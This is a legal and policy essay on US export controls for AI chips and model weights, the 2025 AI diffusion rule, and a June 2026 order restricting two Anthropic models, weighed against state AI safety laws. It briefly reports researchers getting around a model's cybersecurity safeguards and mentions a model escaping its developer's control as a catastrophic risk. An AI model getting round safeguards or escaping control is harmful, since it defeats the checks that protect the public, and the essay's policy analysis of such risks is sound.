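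This is real progress, but answering users' requests is easier than training a model. A training run can require thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and one unreliable part can hold up the rest. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

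### The case for and against the controls

Supporters argue that computing power is the main thing China lacks and that the United States should not supply it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That estimate is lower than the Epoch AI researchers' figure, partly because it compares Huawei with all American production, not just Nvidia's.

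Critics reply that the controls encourage China to become independent of American chips. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, describes Chinese developers adapting to scarce chips by building more efficient models and moving some of their work to Chinese hardware. If this continues, American controls will gradually lose their effect, and American companies will also have lost chip sales to China.

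The critics are probably right that the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. But Hugging Face also notes that China was developing its own chips for years before the current AI boom, so the controls did not start that effort. Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, which suggests China will not be self-sufficient in chips soon.

BIS took a position between the two when it relaxed the rules in January 2026. It justified case-by-case review of H200 sales by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, which supporters of strict controls also cite. Its conditions mostly protect American supply and track who uses the chips. None of the conditions listed in its announcement of the rule requires buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

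There is good evidence that export controls, together with China's own import restrictions, have limited Chinese computing power. Satellite images, sales estimates and Huawei's shortage all support this conclusion, although the exact numbers are uncertain. No study described here measures whether the controls have prevented a catastrophe.

Chip controls can delay the spread of a dangerous model without preventing it. Suppose an American model becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a Chinese developer is nine months behind. If that developer posts a similar model's weights online, people everywhere can download them, including in California. The chip controls would have delayed this by nine months. Governments might use that time to improve their defences, and a shortage of chips would also limit how many copies of the model Chinese companies could run. These are real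 benefits, but a court would have to infer them from data about chips.

A state defending its safety law could use the smuggling estimates and the policy reversals to argue that export controls are an unreliable substitute for the law. The four-year record of chips getting past the controls would help the state most under intermediate scrutiny, where a reasonable prediction can be enough support for a law.

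## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and its control on model weights

Chip controls do not stop the weights of a finished model from spreading. In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to fill this gap with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of model weights as well as chips. The rule contained the first export controls on AI models, according to the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025).

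Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the government announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule. There is therefore no record of whether the control on model weights worked. But the rule's text shows what a developer would be proposing if it offered such a control as the alternative to a safety mandate.

### The dangers BIS named

BIS took its main reasons from a threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Advanced models could have military and intelligence uses, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist human rights violations such as mass surveillance. For example, BIS said a model trained on biological or chemical data could give an amateur lab protocols and help troubleshoot them. It also warned that a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights could keep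 its full abilities permanently.

The rule overlaps considerably with SB 53. Both deal with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. But BIS was also concerned about foreign armies and surveillance states, which do not appear in California's definition of catastrophic risk. BIS wanted to keep models away from "malicious actors", whereas California's definition includes a model that escapes its developer's control.

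BIS expected that slowing the spread of weights would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the weights were available worldwide. A safety mandate has a similar purpose, but the weights control did not require developers to study those risks or develop the mitigations. Whether a developer needed a licence depended mainly on how much computation it had used, whether the weights were public, and who would receive them. A developer that kept its weights in the United States could leave a dangerous model untested without breaking the rule.

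BIS also wanted American companies to stay ahead in AI, which might require them to build data centres abroad, and it wanted people in friendly countries to benefit from American models. These commercial aims explain most of the rule's exceptions.

### The new list entry for weights

The rule added an entry to the control list for the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The entry's identifying code, or ECCN, is 4E091. Parameters here means weights and any other values a model learns in training. The operation count includes fine-tuning but excludes collecting and selecting the training data.

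BIS treated training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

BIS showed how to count operations with a very simple model, in which each weight takes part in about six operations for each piece of training data. Two produce the model's answer and four work out how to correct the weights. The total is:

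training operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

For a language model that has 1 trillion weights and uses all of them on each of 50 trillion fragments of text, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations, which is three times the threshold.

A further provision made it harder to avoid the threshold by training a small model on a large model's outputs. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data and, if the larger model was closed, the operations used to train that model. For example, a developer might train a small model with 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's official total would then be above 3.1 × 10^26, and its weights would be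 on the list.

This covers some forms of distillation, but it would have done little about a Chinese developer that distilled an American model and kept the result for itself. If the developer published the weights instead, they would not be on the list.

The entry also covered weights produced outside the United States. BIS reasoned that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. A French company that trained a closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed an American licence to sell the weights to a company in India.

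One provision affected business between companies within the United States. If an American cloud provider trained a controlled model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company, such as an Indian one, BIS regarded this as a "red flag". The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS waived the deemed-export rule, however, for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a favoured ally, so an Indian engineer at an American developer could have worked with the weights without a licence.

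### Three groups of countries

BIS divided the world into three groups. The first consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The third consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The second consisted of all other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland.

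| Where the buyer has its headquarters | Advanced chips | Closed weights on the list |
|---|---|---|
| United States or one of the 18 allies | No licence for use within the group, once the buyer makes certain promises | No licence, except in Macau and embargoed countries, if the storage site meets security conditions |
| Most other countries | BIS normally grants a licence until the country reaches its cap | BIS normally refuses a licence |
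| Macau or an embargoed country | BIS normally refuses a licence | BIS normally refuses a licence |

The rule restricted weights much more tightly than chips for the middle group of countries. An Indian company, for example, could expect to get some chips but no closed frontier weights. BIS explained that someone who steals a file of weights can copy it and send it anywhere instantly, so a single leak could be impossible to reverse.

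The chip cap for a country in the middle group was a total processing performance of 790 million for 2025 to 2027 combined, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double it for a country whose government promised to protect the chips. Several routes allowed additional chips:

- A single buyer could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence or any effect on the country's cap.
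- A data centre company that BIS had approved for one country could install about 40,000 H100s there by early 2025, rising to about 320,000 by 2027.
- A company from the first group could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. It could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first group, and at most 7 percent in any one country there.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), American companies with the worldwide approval also had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States. BIS set the limits for companies approved in a single country so that the largest clusters there would be about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models. Approved companies also needed permission to train any model that was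 on the new list in countries outside the first group.

A year's delay is the kind of effect the existing chip controls seem to have had on China. BIS was trying to extend those controls to most of the world because it thought chips sold to a neutral country might end up in China.

### Security conditions for storing weights abroad

A company from the first group could keep closed weights abroad without a licence only if it protected them. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the conditions, which companies had to meet by January 15, 2026. They required:

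- annual certification by an outside assessor that the data centre met strict federal security standards;
- round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and no windows in the rooms that house the servers;
- vetting of staff and a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights;
- storage of the weights on devices that no other organisation used;
- limits on how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights.

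The last condition would have made it harder to copy a model gradually without anyone noticing. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company would have had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' requests. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 trillion bytes. A thief could copy it in six months at about 127,000 bytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so many connections would have needed this restriction.

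These conditions are more specific than anything in SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but lets them choose the methods. A state that wanted to prevent theft might reasonably prefer the federal conditions, but the weights control imposed them only on exports. A developer that kept its weights in California did not have to meet them under that control, even though a thief could copy the weights there too.

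### Why BIS left open models alone

The list entry did not cover published weights. It covered a modified version of a published model only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the computation needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted open-weight models because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and thought the best ones were less capable than the best closed models. Open models also helped small research groups study safety and allowed small companies to build products such as translation tools. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", so it could still revisit the exemption.

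A second exclusion covered closed models that were weaker than the best open one. BIS thought nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was available to download. A closed model qualified for the exclusion if it was trained with less computation than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on common benchmarks.

The threshold could therefore rise well above 10^26 as open models improved. The exclusion did not require the best open model to be American, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the American controls by posting a strong enough model online.

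This makes sense if the goal is to keep a technological lead, since there is little point in withholding what rivals already have. It makes less sense as a safety measure, because a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is no less dangerous after another developer releases an equally capable one.

### One model, first closed and then open

Suppose an American developer trains the model described above, with 1 trillion weights and 3 × 10^26 operations, and keeps it closed. Matching the best open model at the time would take 8 × 10^25 operations, so the exclusion for weaker models does not apply. If the diffusion rule were in force, the developer's obligations would depend on what it did with the weights:

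- It could keep them in California and let foreign users reach the model over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access.
- It could copy them to its own data centre in Brazil without a licence if the site met the security conditions.
- It would need a licence to sell a copy to an Indian bank, even for use at the bank's London office, and BIS would normally refuse.
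- It would also need a licence to send a copy to a company in Beijing, with the same presumption of denial.

A year later, the developer posts the same weights on a public website, which requires no licence. The Indian bank and the company in Beijing can both download them. The conditions for approved data centre companies included an "Exemption for Intentional Publication", as AGORA's copy shows, so that nobody could read them as a ban on open release.

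If matching the newly published model takes 2.5 × 10^26 operations, the release would also remove every closed model trained with less computation from the control list, including those of other developers. Other people can modify the published model with up to 6.25 × 10^25 further operations (25 percent of 2.5 × 10^26) and share their version privately across borders without a licence.

The exclusion for published weights made the rule much easier to defend under the First Amendment. In *Bernstein*, the government had required a scientist to get permission before publishing his code, whereas the diffusion rule let developers publish their weights without permission. It mostly restricted companies that kept their weights secret and wanted to give them to selected customers, which looks more like selling a product than communicating ideas.

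Some legal risk would have remained. A researcher in Boston might have wanted to share an unpublished model with a colleague at a university in São Paulo for joint study. BIS would normally have refused a licence, even though the researcher could have released the same weights publicly. If a court decided that weights are speech when researchers share them, it might struggle to see why sending them to one colleague was more dangerous than publishing them.

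The rule's exclusion of published weights also weakens it as a substitute for a domestic law. SB 53 requires a developer to produce a transparency report for a new model, whether the model is closed or open. A stricter state law might require approval before an open release. The diffusion rule would not have restricted the release, after which anyone in California could use the weights. Extending the rule to published weights would have brought back the problem in *Bernstein*.

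### How the government abandoned the rule

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, AP reported. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, reported that BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement.

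Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the Commerce Department had followed the law. On May 12, 2026, GAO (2026), in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect despite the department's press release, because the department had not finished repealing it. The department agreed that the text remained in the federal regulations. It had published two versions of its announcement, one saying it had "announced" a rescission and the other saying it had "initiated" one.

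GAO also decided that the department's blanket refusal to enforce the rule was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so the department had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. GAO rejected the department's argument that it was only using its discretion over enforcement, because it had suspended the licence requirements for everyone rather than setting priorities among cases. At the time of the decision, the department had not submitted the policy to Congress or said whether it would, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

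BIS came close to publishing a replacement in 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26 and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to the government's earlier regulatory agenda, BIS intended to rescind only "portions" of the diffusion rule and issue a "more streamlined framework". The agenda gave no indication of whether the weights control would remain.

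eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exception for companies from the first group was still in the online regulations in late August 2026. By then, the government had gone more than 15 months without enforcing the rule or formally removing it. In principle, a later administration could start enforcing the weights control without writing a new one. That possibility does not settle whether a court would treat such a rule as an available alternative.

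### Criticism of the rule and of its withdrawal

Nvidia, which faced limits on its sales in most of the world, opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, notes that allies and experts also criticised the rule for its vague language and its potential to hinder innovation and international collaboration. Poland, a NATO member, was in the same group as countries with no American security guarantee.

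The complaint about complexity is fair. The rule took up 41 pages of the Federal Register, and even BIS was inconsistent about its details. In its explanation, BIS wrote that developers could add 2 × 10^25 operations to a published model without bringing it under control, but the binding text set the figure at 2.5 × 10^25. BIS expected the rule to generate only about 800 extra submissions, with an ordinary licence application taking half an hour on average. Those estimates leave out the much larger cost of securing data centres and of lost sales.

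Other critics doubted that the government could enforce the rule, an objection the United States Studies Centre lists among the main ones. The control on weights would have been especially difficult to police because weights can be sent abroad over an encrypted connection, without the customs inspection that a shipment of chips can undergo.

The decision to withdraw the rule also drew criticism, although Warren's formal request to GAO concerned the procedure rather than the merits. Jenner & Block pointed out that the concerns behind the rule remained. In January 2025 another law firm, Gibson Dunn, had predicted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the same concerns would continue to motivate officials under President Trump. That prediction looks more accurate for chips than for weights. BIS has since restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese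 companies and for several countries from the old middle group. But it has not enforced the list entry for weights, and when the government restricted two American models in June 2026, it did so by an order to a single company.

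## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

The order concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

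### How the models went offline and came back

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Foreign persons included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, even if they worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

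Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while evaluating the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

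On June 26, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export control, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

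A third letter, dated June 30, ended the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had by then trained a new safeguard that it said blocked the reported problem in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected American organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government about admitting others.

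### Two accounts of the reason

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks thought the flaw could make a cyber weapon usable and called the order a last resort.

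Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the problem as narrow and said it had exposed only minor, known software flaws. The statement added that other public models could find the same flaws and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

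In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global (2026)). But according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

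Both sides accept that someone got around the safeguards, but they disagree about how much it mattered. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, restricting Fable 5 alone would have done little to keep that ability from foreign intelligence services. But Anthropic had the most to lose, and its evidence covers only what the Amazon researchers found. Officials may have worried about what a more determined attacker could get from the model.

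The two sides also had a history of conflict. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes separate litigation over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The company won most of its claims in one federal trial court but lost another case before a divided D.C. Circuit panel in September 2026, and it has asked that court to reconsider.

### The legal basis for the letter

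Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The section expressly allows interim controls, such as telling a person that they need a licence, so it permits "is informed" letters.

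Section 4817 of the U.S. Code allows controls only on technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because "is informed" letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That may be correct, but it does not explain when the government identified the two models as an emerging technology. Four House members from both parties had already asked about this on June 18, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

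Lutnick's other authority was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain military intelligence users or support their work. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers a short list of countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS normally refuses licences under this section.

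The order applied to people from far more countries than those on that list. A Canadian programmer in Toronto and a German student in Ohio both counted as foreign persons, although neither Canada nor Germany is listed. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. However, the firm knows of no earlier case in which BIS used this provision to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

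The government's best answer is that an order limited to users in China would be easy to evade, because items can reach China through other countries. A Chinese intelligence officer could, for example, open an account from Canada. The concern is reasonable, but the officer could also use an American's account, which the order did not prohibit.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Even if Commerce could control the models, it still had to show that answering a foreigner's question was an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when the company and a foreign person exchange it in speech or writing. A Fable 5 user in Toronto types a question and receives an answer, but the weights and source code stay on servers where the user cannot see them.

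*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it a considerable stretch to treat this exchange as a release of the model. It notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The diffusion rule's control-list entry for model weights would not have helped Commerce either, since the rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access.

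Commerce could reply that distillation lets users copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers. But according to Harvard Law Review, giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible. The comparison helps Anthropic, although distillation is more than a theoretical risk, since Chinese developers have been accused of copying models on an industrial scale.

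Rozenshtein suggests that the government could treat a model's answers as the export. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify. This theory could justify controls on certain answers, but it would not explain why a Canadian could not ask Fable 5 to summarise a lease, unless the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The factual dispute between the government and Anthropic was whether the safeguards were that weak. In any case, Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not identify any type of answer.

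Earlier opinions on cloud services from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also favour Anthropic. BIS (2009) advised that renting out computing power was outside the export regulations because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality, information Anthropic lacked in June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS decided in 2011 that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintained their systems. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the 2009 reasoning to foreign customers who run software on an American server without downloading it.

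None of these opinions dealt with a service like Fable 5. The 2009 provider supplied computing power and could not see what its customers ran on it, whereas Anthropic supplies a model that writes the answers. The 2014 opinion is a closer match because the customers were using someone else's software. But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when. A government lawyer could argue that a detailed technical answer from an AI model is such an export.

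The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. But in August it was still in the Senate Banking Committee, according to Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. That is plausible but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubts about a power an agency already has. BIS's later decision, in November 2026, to restrict the supply of chips to overseas data centres may be better evidence, because the agency could have controlled computing rentals directly if it had been confident that remote use was an export.

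### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It relied on Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working in Canada. On June 23, 2026, Legion sued the federal government in Washington, DC, asking the court to set aside the export order. It also said it would ask the court to halt enforcement while the case continued. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

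Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main law behind economic sanctions (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It also disputed that remote access to a model is a release of technology.

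Legion also argued that the government was restricting "informational materials". The Berman Amendment to IEEPA prevents the government from using its sanctions powers to block such materials, which include books and films. Harvard Law Review describes this as a limit that the export regulations lack. But section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology power to control any technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. Legion therefore had a textual argument against Lutnick's use of that power, though not necessarily against his other legal ground.

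It is harder to say whether a hosted model counts as informational material. Its answers are usually text, which supports Legion. The government could reply that the Treasury Department's sanctions rules exempt only material that already exists, while Fable 5 generates an answer only after someone asks for it. This would seriously weaken Legion's case, though a judge might find it odd to protect a book about tax law but not a written answer on the same subject. A court could have accepted Legion's argument without deciding whether the First Amendment covers access to a model.

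The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, leaving little for a court to enjoin, and no court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims. In the encryption cases, the government likewise changed its rules before the appeals courts could settle whether they were lawful. A developer who proposes controls on model access as an alternative to a safety law therefore cannot point to a ruling that Commerce has the power to impose them.

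### An order about foreigners that also stopped Americans

The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic's American customers had no access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Legion, an American company, said the loss threatened its existence.

Anthropic probably could not have kept the models running for Americans alone, given how little time it had and the threat of criminal penalties. The government could still argue that the company chose to disconnect its American customers, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But the Supreme Court considered practical effects in *Playboy*, where it counted the lost daytime hours as a burden on speech even though the cable operators had chosen how to comply.

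A better-designed control might do less harm. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds and put models above those thresholds in a temporary category of the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models were covered. If BIS also gave developers several months to comply, they could set up nationality checks before the rule took effect. Lutnick's June 26 letter shows that a narrower arrangement is possible for business customers, because an approved organisation knows who its employees are.

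That would be harder for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A nationality rule would require Americans to prove their status before using the model, and some would not want to provide a passport. BIS could instead require developers to block users in a few countries. This would spare most people the check, but users could easily evade the block by disguising their location. A published rule could avoid a complete shutdown like the one in June, but it would still have to give up some effectiveness to reduce the burden on Americans. It would also need the procedural safeguards that the encryption licences lacked.

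The way the dispute ended also makes the order look less like an alternative to domestic regulation. Foreigners regained access to Fable 5 after Anthropic strengthened the model's safeguards, even though the company had announced no new way to check nationality. In effect, the government recalled a product until its maker fixed a safety problem, as it might under a domestic safety law.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a House member asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

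## Whether export controls burden less speech than domestic duties

An export order in June 2026 left Anthropic's American customers without access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. A licence requirement for chips bound for Shanghai would not have interrupted their access. Because both are export controls, a developer cannot show that export controls in general burden less speech than a safety mandate. A court would have to compare a particular control with a particular mandate.

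Export controls and domestic duties are hard to compare because they can burden speech in opposite ways. A licence requirement may stop a developer from communicating, while a disclosure duty forces it to communicate. A developer would cite *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), a case about charity fundraisers in which the Supreme Court saw no constitutional difference between compelling and preventing fully protected speech. A state would cite *Zauderer*, an advertising case in which the Court thought a duty to add facts intruded much less on a speaker than a ban.

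### When a rule about equipment becomes a rule about speech

Speakers need things that are not speech, such as premises, paper and processors. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop for up to a year under a public health law because an undercover deputy had seen people soliciting prostitution there. New York's highest court ruled for the shop because an order against the prostitution would burden bookselling less than closing the premises. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3, holding that the First Amendment did not apply because the closure had nothing to do with books, so the state did not have to look for a less restrictive remedy.

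*Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) reached the opposite result. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed the tax, and one newspaper company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few large papers. The Court ruled this way regardless of whether an ordinary sales tax would have cost the company more. A state that dislikes newspapers' coverage can threaten to increase a special tax on them, and Minnesota could have raised the money by taxing businesses generally.

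Under *Arcara*, which reconciles the two cases, the First Amendment limits a rule about non-expressive activity if the rule targets conduct with a significant expressive element or inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. Courts still use the second test. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, Tallman (2026), writing for a Ninth Circuit panel, applied it to a law that forbids employers to punish workers for skipping meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions. California argued that the First Amendment did not apply. The panel disagreed because an employer breaks the law only if the meeting covers certain topics. It kept the law on hold.

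Chip controls resemble the closure in *Arcara* much more than the tax in *Minneapolis Star*, because they apply whether or not the buyer plans to build an AI model. A critic could answer that most buyers want these chips for AI, just as most newsprint buyers want to print newspapers. That objection would be stronger if courts treated AI development as expression and the buyers were American. The current rules may even leave American developers with more chips, since an exporter who seeks case-by-case review of a sale to China must certify that it will not delay any American order.

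A different chip rule could fail the test. If BIS required licences only from companies that train language models, it would single out a group that may be engaged in expression. If BIS refused chips to buyers whose models expressed views it disliked, the case against the rule would be easy to make.

### Licences to share weights or serve users

A licence requirement for weights or model access is a prior restraint if those things count as speech. The leading case on speech licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but prosecuted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system gave cinemas no quick way to challenge a refusal. It required three safeguards:

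- the censor must go to court to stop the film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it;
- any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing situation;
- the court must decide promptly.

Export licensing does not provide them. BIS can refuse a licence without going to court, and it has the same 90 days to act as in *Bernstein*. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from the federal law that normally lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. An exporter can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit considered a claim by a blacklisted Chinese company that BIS had exceeded its powers, but applied a very demanding standard. For either claim, the exporter has to sue, and has to stay silent during the case.

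In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the licensing of 3D-printed gun files was an unlawful prior restraint (Davis, 2016). Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, applied *Freedman* and thought it was. The State Department was supposed to say within 45 days whether the files needed a licence, but it took nearly two years. Congress had also barred courts from reviewing which items the department put on its arms list, and Jones thought this alone should have been enough to invalidate the scheme as applied to online publication. She was writing about the Arms Export Control Act, which BIS does not administer, but the statute BIS does administer also keeps courts from reviewing the agency's ordinary decisions.

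The government's best reply is that *Freedman* applies only to content-based licensing. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require *Freedman*'s safeguards for park event permits, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of arms export rules in *United States v. Mak* (2012), when it upheld a man's conviction for trying to send submarine technology to China. It considered the rules content-neutral because they defined technical data by its function. Jones thought the Supreme Court had undermined this reasoning in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), when it warned that defining speech by its function can be a way of targeting its message. In 2022, however, the Court said that such definitions are not always content-based, so *Mak* remains useful to a government that wants to license weights because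 of what they can do.

Even so, BIS would still have to meet some procedural requirements if its controls were content-neutral. *Thomas* required standards clear enough to guide officials and to let a court review their decisions effectively. Mark and Scher are therefore slightly too generous to the government when they write that a content-neutral scheme which regulates only the time, place and manner of speech does not need procedural safeguards. A licence that BIS can refuse for broad reasons of national security and foreign policy, with little court review afterwards, might fail even the looser *Thomas* test.

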